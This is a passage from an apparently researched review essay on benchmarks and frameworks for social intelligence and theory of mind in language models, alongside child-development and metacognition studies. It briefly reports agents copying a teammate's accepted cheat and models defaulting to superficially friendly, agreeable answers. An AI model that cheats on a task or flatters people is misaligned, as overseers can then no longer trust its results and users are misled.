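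The score of 61.6 doesn't mean much on its own. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists, and on the 21 stories for which people had written lists, Claude scored only 72.9 against them. GPT-5 judged whether two statements of a belief matched, and replacing it with a more lenient Llama model raised scores by 14 to 19 points. The models' ranking changed little, so comparisons between them are more trustworthy than the scores.

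### Predicting someone and adapting to them

In all these tests, the model reads about people and answers questions. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) describes such tasks as "largely predictive and spectatorial". Thorndike's distinction between understanding people and acting wisely among them applies here too, because a model may predict what someone will do but not use the prediction.

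*Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes literal theory of mind, the ability to predict other agents, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to them. The paper measures both with 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always makes the same move. If the opponent always plays rock, a player should soon notice and play paper every time.

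A win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Riemer and colleagues measured adaptation by regret, the difference between the points a player could have won and the points it won. Always winning gives a regret of 0 per round, and playing at random gives about 1. They also calculated the regret each player would have had if it had acted on its own predictions.

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round | Regret if it had followed its predictions |
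|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| LLaMA-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.54 |

LLaMA-2 could predict its opponent's next move 92 per cent of the time but played little better than chance. A reasoning model won nearly every round despite poor predictions, though its results were much less consistent against opponents that reacted to its moves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls this difference between prediction and action the "knowing-doing gap".

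Riemer and colleagues argue convincingly that a test of prediction can't replace a test of adaptation, but it is less clear that both tests measure theory of mind. A few lines of code that count past moves can predict that an opponent will play "rock" without representing what the opponent believes or wants. When the researchers told another model, Llama 3 70B, exactly what its opponent would do next, it still had a regret of 0.24 per round. It had nothing left to infer about the opponent, so the regret came from its inability to act on what it had been told.

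In a newer game, players do have to think about what the other player knows. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, gave two copies of a model different professions and had them try to choose the same word without communicating. In one scenario, the players are a tailor and a surgeon, and the words are "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". The best choice depends on who knows what:

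- If both know each other's profession, they should choose "stitches", which suits both.
- If only the tailor knows, both should choose "scalpel", because the surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring.
- If neither knows, they should choose "bicycle", which has nothing to do with either profession.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost perfect in the first two situations but did poorly in the third unless prompted to consider what the other player knew. When one player lacked information, most of the other 13 models made the expected match only about 20 to 30 per cent of the time. They often confused their own information with the other player's.

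Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the ten scenarios and classified the errors, which may have helped its score. Rocca and colleagues have not yet tested people, and two strangers might not both choose "bicycle" either, since each would have to notice that it is the odd one out and trust the other to notice it too.

### When a program keeps the record

Results from CogToM, OmniToM and the word game suggest that models have trouble tracking who knows what. In *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much this contributes to models' errors on long stories. A model might misread the events, read them correctly but lose track of the situation as it changes, or understand the situation but misjudge what someone believes or wants. An ordinary score doesn't distinguish these errors, so Yi and colleagues gave part of the work to a conventional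 computer program.

The program follows fixed rules for seven actions, such as moving, opening and telling. Each rule states what must be true before the action and what changes after it. For example, Karen can open the microwave only if she and the microwave are both in the kitchen. Once she opens it, she has seen everything inside. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model reads the story and writes down the starting situation in the program's notation.
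2. It turns the story into a list of actions.
3. The program carries out the actions in order and ignores any that the rules don't allow. It keeps a record of where everyone is and what each person has seen and heard.
4. The model reads this record and answers the question.

Yi and colleagues used this procedure on MMToM-QA, which asks about the beliefs and goals of one person in a home, and MuMa-ToM, in which several people act and talk. They also tried an intermediate version in which the model listed the events but the program didn't track their effects. These are the results for GPT-4o:

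| | MMToM-QA | MuMa-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| Model reads the story and answers | 61.4% | 41.8% |
| Model lists the events first, without the program's record | 77.4% | 79.6% |
| Model lists the events and the program keeps the record | 88.3% | 88.8% |
| People | 82.5% | 93.5% |

With the program's help, GPT-4o did better than people on the first set and came within five points of them on the second. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 69.4 to 90.9 per cent on the first set and from 58.6 to 88.6 per cent on the second. Most of GPT-4o's improvement came from listing the events, which added 16.0 points on the first set and 37.8 on the second. The program's record added another 10.9 and 9.2 points. Both are part of state tracking in the broad sense of keeping a correct record of what happened and who saw or heard it.

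The researchers supplied some of the understanding when they wrote the rules. When GPT-4o had to write its own, it scored 74.9 and 78.9 per cent, slightly below the intermediate version. A model working alone has to identify that somebody opened a microwave and also infer what follows from opening it.

Yi and colleagues inspected 40 of the errors that GPT-4o still made with the program's help, 20 from each set. The record was wrong or incomplete in 13 of them. In the other 27 it was correct, but the model reasoned incorrectly about beliefs or about what someone would have done in other circumstances. In one story, Karen opens and closes the fridge, then opens the microwave, which contains a bag of chips, and closes that too. Asked whether she is more likely to want the chips or a remote control, GPT-4o chose the chips, although she had just seen them and left them there.

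Reasoning caused most of the errors GPT-4o made with the program's help, but not most of those it made without it. With help, it was wrong about 12 per cent of the time. If 27 in 40 of those errors came from reasoning, they amount to about 8 per cent of all questions. Without help, it was wrong on 39 per cent of MMToM-QA and 58 per cent of MuMa-ToM. Errors made despite a correct record would then be about a fifth of the original errors on MMToM-QA and an eighth on MuMa-ToM. These figures are rough because 40 errors is a small sample and a clear record may also make the reasoning easier.

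On MMToM-QA, questions about beliefs contributed little to the improvement. GPT-4o's score rose only from 85.3 to 91.0 per cent on these questions, but from 43.5 to 85.7 per cent on questions about goals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did no better on beliefs with the program than without it. A list of what Karen has already seen helps show what she isn't looking for, so better tracking can improve judgements about what people want.

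Much of the difficulty of these tests therefore came from state tracking, which belongs mainly to situational awareness. A model could gain tens of points on MuMa-ToM by following events better, without reasoning any better about minds. MuMa-ToM scores would then correlate with scores on a test of situational awareness, even if theory of mind and situational awareness were otherwise unrelated.

This conclusion applies to stories in which a few simple rules determine what each event changes. On a third set, which consists of conversations that speakers join and leave, GPT-4o scored 80.0 per cent with the program's help, while people scored 87.5 per cent. Sarcastic remarks and tactful hints don't follow rules like these, so the result can't be extended to tests of irony or embarrassment.

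### Whether tracking who saw what is theory of mind

A defender of these tests could reply that keeping track of who saw what is itself part of theory of mind, since Sally's belief is false only because she missed something. The reply has some force against Yi and colleagues, because their program records what each person has seen and heard as well as physical facts. One of its rules is that people who enter a room see the objects visible in it. The see-know task tests much the same principle, and Tong and colleagues count that task as theory of mind, so by their standard the program did some of the theory-of-mind reasoning.

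Still, as in the example of the grandmother's birthday dinner, inferring a belief takes a step beyond recording who was present. A 2024 study by Chani Jung and colleagues, cited by Bawatneh and colleagues, found that models may identify what a character perceived but struggle to infer what the character believes.

Sahin and colleagues looked inside the language model Qwen2.5-14B for a difference between beliefs and other outdated records. They used three kinds of problem with the same structure. In the first, a person misses a change and has a false belief. In the second, someone takes a photograph before the change, so it shows the old situation. In the third, a computer program copies a list and then alters the original, and the copy keeps the old value, just as Sally keeps her old belief. If the program only gives the list a second name, both names show the new value, which matches the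 up-to-date belief of someone who watched Anne move the marble.

They then studied the model's attention heads, which carry information from one part of a text to another. They copied one head's output at a time from one problem to another and measured how far the answer shifted. Largely the same heads mattered for all three kinds of problem. The heads' effects on belief problems correlated 0.76 with their effects on photograph problems and 0.87 with their effects on code problems. A signal taken from the photograph problems changed answers about beliefs slightly more than the signal taken from the belief problems did.

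So this model seems to solve false-belief tests partly with a general mechanism for detecting that a record is out of date. That counts against the tests under Quesque and Rossetti's second condition, because a simpler process than theory of mind may be enough to pass them. But the overlap was incomplete, since the signal from beliefs had 68 per cent as much effect on photograph problems as the photographs' own signal, and 36 per cent as much effect on code as the code's own. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also does something specific to beliefs. One human brain region responds much more to false beliefs than to false photographs, although researchers dispute how to interpret this.

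Yi and colleagues' program could help settle how much of the missing skill is social. Researchers could run it once with a record of only where people and objects are, and once with a record that also includes what each person has seen and heard. If the first record brought nearly all the improvement, the models' main difficulty would be following physical events. If scores rose only with the second, the defender would have a stronger case. Researchers could then replace the characters with security cameras and ask the models what each camera has recorded. A model that did just as badly with cameras would have trouble with viewpoints in general, whether or not they belonged to people.

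## Three frameworks of 2026 that divide social intelligence differently

Between March and October 2026, three teams published new ways of dividing social intelligence. None used the four-component list behind InterIntent, though all three kept theory of mind. Google DeepMind moved self-regulation and self-awareness out of social ability. The other two teams tested leading models on abilities that the list leaves out, such as communicating well and knowing local customs.

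### NICE and its eleven dimensions

Qi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *NICE*, asked experts what the parts of social intelligence should be. They started from eight theories of human social ability, including Thorndike's and Guilford's, and interviewed ten experts to draw up a first list. Sixteen experts then rated whether each entry was necessary, relevant and distinct from the others, and a focus group of five merged entries that overlapped. Nine experts then compared the entries in pairs and judged which mattered more. The researchers used the answers of the seven most consistent experts to weight each entry. Twenty-three people took part in all, some in several stages.

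The result was four categories (Norm, Interaction, Cognition and Experience) and 11 dimensions. In the underlying theory, people take in social information, respond to it and learn from what happens, and social norms guide every step. The last two columns give the average scores of 14 people and five models on the resulting test.

| Category | Dimension | Weight | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
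| Cognition | Social perception | 14% | 66.7% | 78.9% |
| | Social understanding | 22% | 81.5% | 80.6% |
| Interaction | Communication | 16% | 51.8% | 42.8% |
| | Using emotional information | 11% | 82.7% | 95.6% |
| | Relationship management | 5% | 84.6% | 85.1% |
| | Self-consistency | 5% | 58.3% | 72.2% |
| Experience | Learning by imitation | 8% | 60.7% | 63.9% |
| | Adaptive learning | 8% | 68.5% | 78.9% |
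| Norm | Sociocultural intelligence | 4% | 71.4% | 67.2% |
| | Social responsibility | 4% | 72.6% | 90.0% |
| | Moral and ethical intelligence | 3% | 73.2% | 71.7% |
| **All items, unweighted** | | | **70.4%** | **75.1%** |

Agreement among experts shows that the list matches what specialists mean by social intelligence, but not that the 11 dimensions are separate abilities. Testing that would take scores from many people or models. The weights are opinions about importance, so a different panel might have given morality more than 3 per cent.

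The test has 137 questions. Two researchers adapted 88 from existing tests and experiments and wrote the other 49. Twelve reviewers checked them all. Each question describes a situation and gives three possible responses, which the test-taker ranks from best to worst. Only a completely correct order counts, so guessing would succeed one time in six.

Overall, the models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, beat the people by 4.7 points. But a higher score means closer agreement with the experts' ranking, and when most of the 14 people disagreed with the experts, the people may not have been wrong. The models' biggest lead was in social responsibility, which covers guarding confidential information and explaining an AI system's reasoning to humans. The second is hardly a human social skill, and developers train models to do both.

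People and models scored about the same on social understanding, the dimension closest to theory of mind. Models scored clearly higher on self-consistency, the ability to keep a stable role, personality and style. But the questions test whether someone can recognise a consistent response among three written ones. A model could do that well and still drift out of character in a long conversation, and most people have a fairly stable personality without ever practising this kind of recognition.

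Communication was the only dimension on which people had a clear lead, but the evidence is weak. It has 12 questions worth 8.3 points each, so the nine-point gap is about one question. People also scored lower on communication than on any other dimension. Reviewers gave these questions the lowest marks of any dimension for clear wording and a stable ranking, so some of the difficulty may come from doubtful answers.

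Qi and colleagues go further and trace the weakness to particular skills, such as communication over several turns and nonverbal communication. But the six skills share only 12 questions, so one odd question can decide the result. Claude Opus 4.7 got every question on multi-turn communication right and every one on nonverbal communication wrong, while Qwen3.6-Plus did the reverse.

One nonverbal question is about how to behave at a first meeting. Ten of the 14 people ranked "bowing at 180 degrees" last, but Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 always ranked it second, and GPT-5.5 described the bow as a sign of politeness. Qi and colleagues conclude that models overvalue deference. But a 180-degree bow would require folding the body in half, so the models may just have failed to picture it. De Haan and colleagues suspected a similar failure when models misjudged whether a flower was in plain view.

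The statistics also overstate how firm the results are. Qi and colleagues ran each of the five models three times and counted the results as 15 models. Repeated runs add little information because a model usually gives the same answers again. On the communication questions, a model's three runs were all right or all wrong in 78 per cent of cases. If each model counts only once, an overall gap as large as the one they found would occur by chance about 3 times in 100, but they reported less than 1 in 1,000. For communication, the figure is about 6 in 100, which is above the usual cut-off of 5 in 100.

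Qi and colleagues acknowledge two further limits. The situations are Chinese, so some of the norms may not hold elsewhere. The test also consists of fixed text, so it can't show how a model combines several abilities as a conversation develops.

### Social Arena: people choose the better reply

*Social Arena* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) reviews existing tests of language models and reduces social intelligence to three abilities. Role-playing means keeping a character's voice and manner consistent, which people do naturally but models may not. Mental-state reasoning is theory of mind, applied to oneself as well as to others. Behavioural reasoning means working out what to say or do and doing it well.

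They wanted a wide range of situations, so they described each one by six features:

- whether a user is taking part (two options)
- whether two people or a group are involved (two)
- how the people are related, for example as family, as boss and employee, or as strangers (five)
- whether their interests conflict (three)
- what need is at stake, such as safety or esteem (five)
- whether the setting is formal (two)

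Multiplying these gives 600 combinations. A language model wrote scenarios to fit them, and 5,702 remained after people checked them. The rules excluded trivial quarrels, serious crime, major betrayal and most situations involving grave illness, so the findings may not extend to the hardest conversations.

In one scenario, two former colleagues meet for coffee. Alex's company has just raised money, while Jamie's department is losing staff and Jamie has been answering emails at two in the morning. The model takes Alex's next turn, writing first Alex's private thoughts, sorted by type of mental state (such as emotions, beliefs or intentions), and then a reply of one to three sentences. At least three annotators compare the thoughts and replies of two unnamed models. They choose the better one or rate both good or both poor, and they must give reasons. Wang and colleagues collected 17,676 votes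 on 15 models and ranked the models with Elo ratings, a scoring system based on wins and losses that is also used in chess. GPT-5.1, Qwen3-Max and Doubao-Seed-1.8 ranked highest, with similar ratings.

Annotators often disagreed. All three gave the same verdict in 39 per cent of cases and two of the three did in 53 per cent, so any two annotators agreed about 57 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues compare their results with the 25 per cent agreement expected from random guessing among four equally likely verdicts. But 83 per cent of the votes favoured one reply or the other, and people who guessed at those rates would agree about 37 per cent of the time. Kappa, the measure of agreement that Liu and colleagues used for InterIntent, is therefore only about 0.3. A ranking based on thousands of votes can still be dependable, but a single verdict is weak evidence of which reply is better.

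### Understanding, acting and problem-solving

*Social Arena* claims that the main weakness of current models lies in "acting, not understanding". Wang and colleagues used language models to sort the annotators' comments into 100 recurring points, and six of the ten most common were about behaviour. However, 60 of the 100 points are about behaviour, so we would expect six in the top ten if behavioural points were typically as common as the others. Comments on mental-state reasoning were also overwhelmingly negative.

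The two abilities are even harder to separate because annotators were told to count an accurate reading of someone's feelings as better only if it led to better behaviour. A model that understood Jamie perfectly but acted poorly on that understanding could therefore lose marks for both. Models may well understand more than they can use, as Riemer and colleagues' games of rock, paper, scissors suggest, but these votes don't establish it.

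The evidence that rankings depend on the scenario is better. Wang and colleagues ranked the models separately for each type of scenario and compared the rankings. They also randomly split each type's data into two halves to see how much a ranking would change by chance. For conflict, friendship, family, romance and several other types, the rankings from the two halves agreed well with each other but not with the rankings for other types. So a model that is good at calming a quarrel may be a poor choice for a romantic scene. Workplace and business rankings resembled the ranking for conflict, probably because many of those scenarios also involved a conflict.

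Each pair of models was matched only 50 to 80 times in total, so there are few comparisons within any one scenario type. Even so, the result fits Cantor and Kihlstrom's view that social intelligence is knowledge of particular situations better than the view that it is a single ability. It also means the overall ranking depends on how many scenarios of each type the test includes.

Wang and colleagues also claim that social intelligence is "largely orthogonal" to problem-solving, or nearly unrelated to it. Their evidence is two pairs of models, one of them GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, that score about the same on technical tests but very differently on this one. They don't report the correlation across all 15 models, and two such pairs would be easy to find even if it were high. Their ranking also gives a reason to doubt the claim, because the small models came last, and small models are usually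 weaker at technical work too.

### Google DeepMind's cognitive framework

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists ten faculties for judging how close AI systems are to artificial general intelligence, roughly the full range of human cognitive ability. Eight are building blocks, such as memory, attention and reasoning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that draw on several building blocks.

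Their appendix divides the faculties into smaller abilities, and these are the ones that bear on the four components:

- **Social cognition** covers social perception (reading faces, voices and body language), theory of mind and social skills. The social skills are acting according to norms, cooperation, negotiation, deception and persuasion.
- **Metacognition** is knowledge and control of one's own thinking. It covers knowing one's limits, what one knows and how one tends to behave, judging how likely one is to be right, and noticing and correcting errors.
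- **Executive functions** cover setting and keeping goals, planning, holding back habitual responses, switching between tasks, resolving conflicts between goals, and working memory.

Self-awareness therefore falls mostly under metacognition and self-regulation mostly under executive functions, both of which are outside social cognition. There is a good case for this arrangement, since people need self-control to finish a tax return alone as well as to keep their temper with a colleague. Situational awareness has no category of its own and is divided among perception, attention, planning and social perception.

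Burnell and colleagues call social cognition a composite because social life draws on the other faculties. This overlap will complicate any scores. A realistic test of negotiation requires planning and self-control, so its results should correlate with tests of executive functions even if social cognition and executive functions are distinct faculties.

The framework also leaves out what Burnell and colleagues call propensities, meaning what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. They consider these important but outside the scope of a list of abilities. An agent that can keep to its goal but copies a teammate's accepted cheat, as many did in Vaid's experiments, would therefore lose no marks for executive functions, provided the test elicited its best performance.

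The framework is a plan for testing and contains no results, and its example profiles describe imaginary systems. Burnell and colleagues propose giving each system many different tasks for each faculty, with questions that have never been public, and comparing its performance with that of a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. This sample would be a much better human comparison than 14 educated Chinese speakers. Varying the format of the tasks for each faculty would also address part of Campbell and Fiske's problem.

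Most of the tests still had to be built. In *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), Google announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes for tests of the five faculties where the gaps were largest, including social cognition, metacognition and executive functions.

### Two earlier schemes: SESI and SocialEval

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Academically intelligent LLMs are not necessarily socially intelligent*, built a test called SESI on the popular books of Goleman and Albrecht. It covers five abilities:

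- **Empathy:** inferring what others think, feel and intend.
- **Social cognition:** understanding complicated social situations.
- **Self-presentation:** expressing oneself effectively.
- **Influence:** shaping how things turn out.
- **Concern:** noticing what others need and acting on it.

The first two are about understanding people and the other three about acting among them, so SESI covers both halves of Thorndike's definition.

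Its multiple-choice questions come from a Reddit forum for relationship advice, and the correct answer to each summarises the five most popular replies, which may be indignant or funny rather than wise. GPT-3.5 wrote these summaries and also scored highest, at 55.2 per cent, slightly ahead of GPT-4. One older model scored 0.4 per cent, far below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so it must have failed to answer in a usable form.

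The most common mistake for most models was superficial friendliness, such as recommending tolerance no matter how badly someone had behaved. Models instructed to be disagreeable scored higher than models instructed to be agreeable. Xu and colleagues also argue that social intelligence is distinct from academic intelligence, because SESI scores correlated less with academic tests than those tests did with one another. But SESI scores still correlated strongly with a reading comprehension test (more than 0.7, based on their published scores), which is further reason to doubt that social and technical ability are nearly unrelated in models.

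*SOCIALEVAL* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) takes its abilities from a psychological inventory of behavioural, emotional and social skills, which has 32 abilities under five headings: social engagement, cooperation, self-management, emotional resilience and innovation. Self-management has 12 of them, including goal regulation and self-reflection. Screenwriters wrote 153 branching stories in which the test-taker plays the main character and chooses what to say at each turning point. The score is the share of stories in which the character achieves a social goal, such as getting a bully to stop.

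In the Chinese version, people succeeded in 61.8 per cent of the stories and the best model in 47.1 per cent. In a second task based on the same stories, the test-taker had to pick the line that showed a particular ability, such as persuasion, and the gap was 2.6 points (80.2 against 77.6 per cent). The smaller gap suggests that models understand more than they can put to use. The models are now outdated, but this looks like better evidence than the Social Arena votes because both tasks use the same stories.

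The difference is smaller per choice, though, because a story involves 5.5 choices on average. If a single wrong choice were enough to ruin a story, people would be choosing correctly about 91.6 per cent of the time and the best model about 87.2 per cent, a gap of 4.4 points. Much of the apparent difference between understanding and acting could therefore come from small errors adding up.

Chen and colleagues also found that models preferred kind and positive lines even when these led to failure, whereas people adapted more. This resembles the superficial friendliness that Xu and colleagues reported.

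### What happens to the four components

The table shows where each of the four components appears in the five schemes, followed by three abilities not among the four.

| | NICE | Social Arena | DeepMind's framework | SESI | SocialEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Situational awareness** | Partly, in social perception | Partly, in what characters can see and hear | Spread over several faculties | Partly, in social cognition | No close match |
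| **Self-regulation** | Partly, in self-consistency and adaptive learning | Only as staying in character | Outside social cognition, in executive functions | Absent | Self-management and emotional resilience |
| **Self-awareness** | Absent | Only as the character's own mental states | Outside social cognition, in metacognition | Absent | Self-reflection, one of 32 abilities |
| **Theory of mind** | Social understanding | Mental-state reasoning | One of three parts of social cognition | Empathy | Perspective-taking, one of 32 abilities |
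| **Communication and influence** | Communication and relationship management | Behavioural reasoning | Social skills | Self-presentation and influence | Social engagement |
| **Norms** | A category of its own | In the judging rules only | Social skills | Partly, in social cognition | Ethical competence and rule-following |
| **Learning from experience** | A category of its own | Absent | Outside social cognition, in learning | Absent | Partly, in adaptability |

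Theory of mind appears in all five schemes, although its share ranges from a third of Social Arena's abilities to one of SocialEval's 32. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the schemes are not independent. Several cite the same writers, including Thorndike and Goleman, and researchers who have read the same books tend to produce similar lists.

Self-awareness gets the least coverage, since only SocialEval, under self-reflection, counts a model's knowledge of itself as part of its social ability. Social Arena requires a model to describe a character's own feelings, such as Alex's unease, but the character is fictional, so this doesn't test what the model knows about itself. NICE's self-consistency sounds similar but is a different ability, since a person can behave consistently without knowing why. The schemes disagree more about self-regulation, which makes up a large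 part of SocialEval, while Burnell and colleagues place it elsewhere and Xu and colleagues leave it out.

The most serious omission from the list of four is communication. Two of the four components concern understanding situations and other people, and two concern oneself, so none covers what a person says or does to somebody else. A doctor might grasp what is happening in the consulting room, recognise her own unease, stay calm and see that her patient is frightened, yet still explain the diagnosis in words the patient can't follow. All five of the other schemes include this kind of skill, as Thorndike's definition requires.

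The four components also omit social norms and can't easily make up for their absence. A guest at a wedding in another country may read everyone's mood correctly and still not know whether to bring money or a gift. Knowledge of norms also transfers less well between cultures than any other part of social intelligence, so researchers who score it have to specify whose norms they are using.

### Ranked answers, votes and live conversation

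These schemes differ as much in how they score social intelligence as in how they divide it. Written questions are easy to mark and can test one skill at a time. Qi and colleagues avoided taking situations straight from real life because those call on several abilities at once, and a failure could come from any of them. With written questions, however, test-takers can only choose among responses that somebody else has written.

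To measure how much this matters, Chen and colleagues asked five models to write the main character's next line themselves. Annotators found that about 67 per cent of the lines in Chinese and 60 per cent in English resembled one of the test's options. In those cases, the models had chosen that option about 80 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues take this as support for multiple choice, but multiplying the two figures shows that the chosen option resembled the model's own line in only about half of all cases.

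Votes on free replies avoid this problem and need no answer key, but they are expensive. Wang and colleagues spent $132,400 on annotators, or about $7.50 a vote. Votes also show only which of two models is better, so the top model could still be worse than most people. Replacing the annotators with language models would save money, but on 152 cases that experts had judged, four language models agreed with the experts only 43 to 45 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for individual human annotators.

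A single reply also leaves out what happens next. Wang and colleagues found that annotators cared a great deal about whether a reply would repair or damage a relationship, but the annotators had to imagine that effect because the conversation ended with the reply. Wang and colleagues chose single replies partly because longer conversations cost more to judge.

In a live conversation, a speaker has to deal with the consequences of a tactless remark, but such conversations are hard to score. SOTOPIA, a 2023 test in which models talk to each other over several turns, uses a language model as judge, and Wang and colleagues' results give reason to distrust such judges. Games like Avalon are easier to score but, as with InterIntent, they also test skill at the game. SocialEval is a compromise in which choices have consequences but the other characters follow a script.

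Neither Qi and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues compared their scores with those from another social test, so there is no evidence yet that NICE and Social Arena would rank the same models alike. Researchers could check by giving the same models a quarrel between flatmates in three formats. Each model would rank three written replies, write its own reply for people to judge, and talk the quarrel through with a live partner. Repeating this with many quarrels and enough models would show whether a model that communicates well in one format also does so in the others.

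## How far the four components overlap

Google DeepMind's framework places self-regulation and self-awareness outside social cognition. Whether that is right depends on how much the four components overlap, and why. Scores on two components can correlate because of how researchers define the components, because the tests require the same skills, or because a common ability underlies both.

School exams illustrate three reasons why two sets of scores may agree. Marks in history and geography may agree because both syllabuses include the Silk Road, which is an overlap by definition. Both exams may be timed essays that favour fast writers, which is a shared task demand. Or the same pupils may do well in both because they reason well, which is a common ability. The school could remove the Silk Road from one syllabus and give one exam orally. If the marks still agreed, a common ability would be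 the most likely reason.

### The six pairs

Four components make six pairs, and most of the pairs overlap in more than one way.

| Pair | Overlap by definition | Shared task demands | Evidence of a common ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness and theory of mind | Partly: anticipating events among people means predicting what they will do | Strong: both need a record of who saw and heard what | Weak |
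| Situational awareness and self-regulation | Slight: Bandura includes judging one's circumstances | Yes: people must notice a change before they can respond to it | Weak |
| Situational awareness and self-awareness | Only in the AI-safety sense, which covers a model's knowledge of itself | Yes, when both tests rely on reading a transcript | Weak |
| Self-regulation and self-awareness | Yes: both include monitoring oneself | Yes: noticing one's own errors helps with both | Weak |
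| Self-regulation and theory of mind | No | Yes: false-belief tests require holding back the obvious answer | Some, but it may be one ability helping another |
| Self-awareness and theory of mind | Yes: both concern mental states | Yes: both often require putting mental states into words | The most, from experiments on confidence |

The demand shared by the first pair is large enough to measure. GPT-4o's theory-of-mind scores rose by tens of points when a conventional program kept track of events for it. Self-regulation scores can also depend on keeping track of events. In the trading simulation, an agent that doesn't notice that its fund has reached the target size will fail to switch goals, however firmly it holds to its instructions, and will lose marks for self-regulation.

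Self-regulation and self-awareness are hard to separate even by definition. *Metacognition and Cognitive Flexibility in Autistic and Neurotypically‐Developing Populations* defines metacognition as tracking one's own mental states, evaluating one's decisions and controlling one's behaviour. The first two belong to self-awareness and the third to self-regulation, so a test built on this definition would mix the two components by design. Self-awareness and theory of mind do differ in whose mind they concern, and *The difference between metacognition and mindreading* suggests this may be the main difference between them.

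### Self-control and false beliefs in children

Many studies of young children have examined the link between self-regulation and theory of mind. In *Relations between false belief understanding and executive function in early childhood*, Devine and Hughes (2014) combined 102 studies of 9,994 children aged three to six. Children who did better on tests of executive function, such as those that require holding back a habitual response, also tended to do better on false-belief tests. The average correlation was 0.38, so the two sets of scores shared about 14 per cent of their variation.

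Shared task demands explain part of the correlation between self-control and false-belief performance. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* points out that a child has to hold back the obvious answer and remember both where the marble is and where Sally thinks it is. The correlation was weaker for false-belief tests that need no deliberate answer, such as those that record where a child looks. We would expect this if self-control helps children give the right answer.

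Self-control also seems to help children learn about other minds. Early executive function predicted later false-belief scores, even after Devine and Hughes allowed for earlier false-belief scores and verbal ability, but early false-belief scores did not predict later executive function. This counts against theories that children must understand minds before they can control their own. It fits the idea that children who can set aside their own view learn more about other people's. But one ability can help another develop without the two being the same, as good eyesight helps children learn to read, so a test of one should not be used as a test of the other.

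The link between theory of mind and executive function may change as children grow. In *Theory of Mind in Middle Childhood*, Devine, White and colleagues tested 137 children at about ages six and ten. The two abilities correlated at each age, but neither predicted the other over time, so by middle childhood shared task demands may explain most of the overlap. Theory of mind at six did predict teachers' later ratings of social competence, even after accounting for executive function, verbal ability and family background, so it seems to capture something about children's social lives beyond self-control.

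Language is another possible explanation for the correlation, since children need it to follow both the stories and the instructions. Li and Leung (2024), in *The roles of language and executive function*, tested 160 Mandarin-speaking children. Language predicted false-belief reasoning after they allowed for age and executive function, while the link with executive function was less robust. *Emotional understanding in Japanese children 3–6 years* reports no significant link between executive function and theory of mind. A single small study can easily miss a correlation of 0.38, but these results make it unlikely that false-belief tests mainly measure self-control.

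### Self-knowledge as mind-reading turned inward

Gallup thought that self-awareness comes first, and that people understand others by drawing on their own experience. The philosopher Peter Carruthers reverses the order, arguing that people evolved a system for reading other minds and then turned it on themselves. People may still know themselves better than others do, because the system can use information that nobody else has, such as their inner speech and bodily feelings. A third view is that separate systems in the brain handle self-awareness and theory of mind.

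*Linking Metacognition and Mindreading* (Nicholson, Williams, Carruthers and colleagues, 2020) tested these theories, first by comparing 25 autistic children and teenagers with 25 others of similar age and IQ. Autistic people tend to find mind-reading harder, so if people use the same system to understand their own minds and other people's, autistic people should also judge their own minds less accurately.

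On each trial, participants chose the lighter of two blue patches, or the one with more dots. They then answered "Are you confident?" If they said yes, they won or lost 30 points depending on whether their choice was right, and if they said no, they won or lost 10. A second version had the same stakes but never mentioned confidence. Participants instead chose between two shapes to place a large or small bet. The autistic group's statements of confidence distinguished right choices from wrong ones less well than the other group's did, but the two groups' bets were about equally accurate.

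An autistic child might have two unrelated difficulties, so the researchers next tried to interfere with mind-reading in adults without autism. Some adults did the patch task alone, and others did it while listening to short phrases and naming each speaker's state of mind. For "That's not what I was told", for example, they had to choose between "uneasy" and "provoked". The extra task lowered a measure of how well stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, from 1.76 to 1.13. It barely affected the bets (1.38 against 1.33).

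Any second task might have been distracting, so two more groups judged only whether each speaker was male or female. Their confidence was not significantly less accurate than that of people who did the patch task alone. This supports the idea that self-knowledge and mind-reading compete for the same resource, but the comparison is not decisive. When the speakers used ordinary sentences, the difference between judging their sex and judging their state of mind was only just significant. Nicholson and colleagues also acknowledge that choosing between "uneasy" and "provoked" may be harder than choosing between "male" and "female".

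The experiment with adults also can't rule out Gallup's view. If people understand others by first consulting their own minds, a mind-reading task will occupy the system for self-knowledge too, so the result is mainly evidence against separate systems for the two abilities. Autistic people with poor mind-reading but intact self-knowledge would be good evidence against Carruthers, and some studies have found signs of this pattern. *Putting Your Money Where Your Mouth is* (Carpenter, Williams and Nicholson, 2019) found that autistic adults judged their own accuracy as well as comparable adults did, although they took longer. *Reduced Susceptibility to the Dunning–Kruger Effect in Autistic Employees* reviews other studies with mixed results and concludes that the findings may depend on the measure, the participants' age and the demands of the task.

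The timing of children's development fits Carruthers's theory but doesn't support it much. According to *The future of metacognition research*, children begin to report their own confidence at four or five, about when they begin to pass theory-of-mind tests. Executive function and language are also developing quickly at that age, which could explain why the two abilities appear together.

These experiments also cover only a small part of self-awareness, since knowing whether one has picked the lighter patch is very different from knowing why one is angry with a sister. The results for language models fit Carruthers's theory more closely on dispositions, because models seem to predict their own behaviour using the same general ideas about AI assistants that they apply to other models.

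### When noisy tests make one ability look like two

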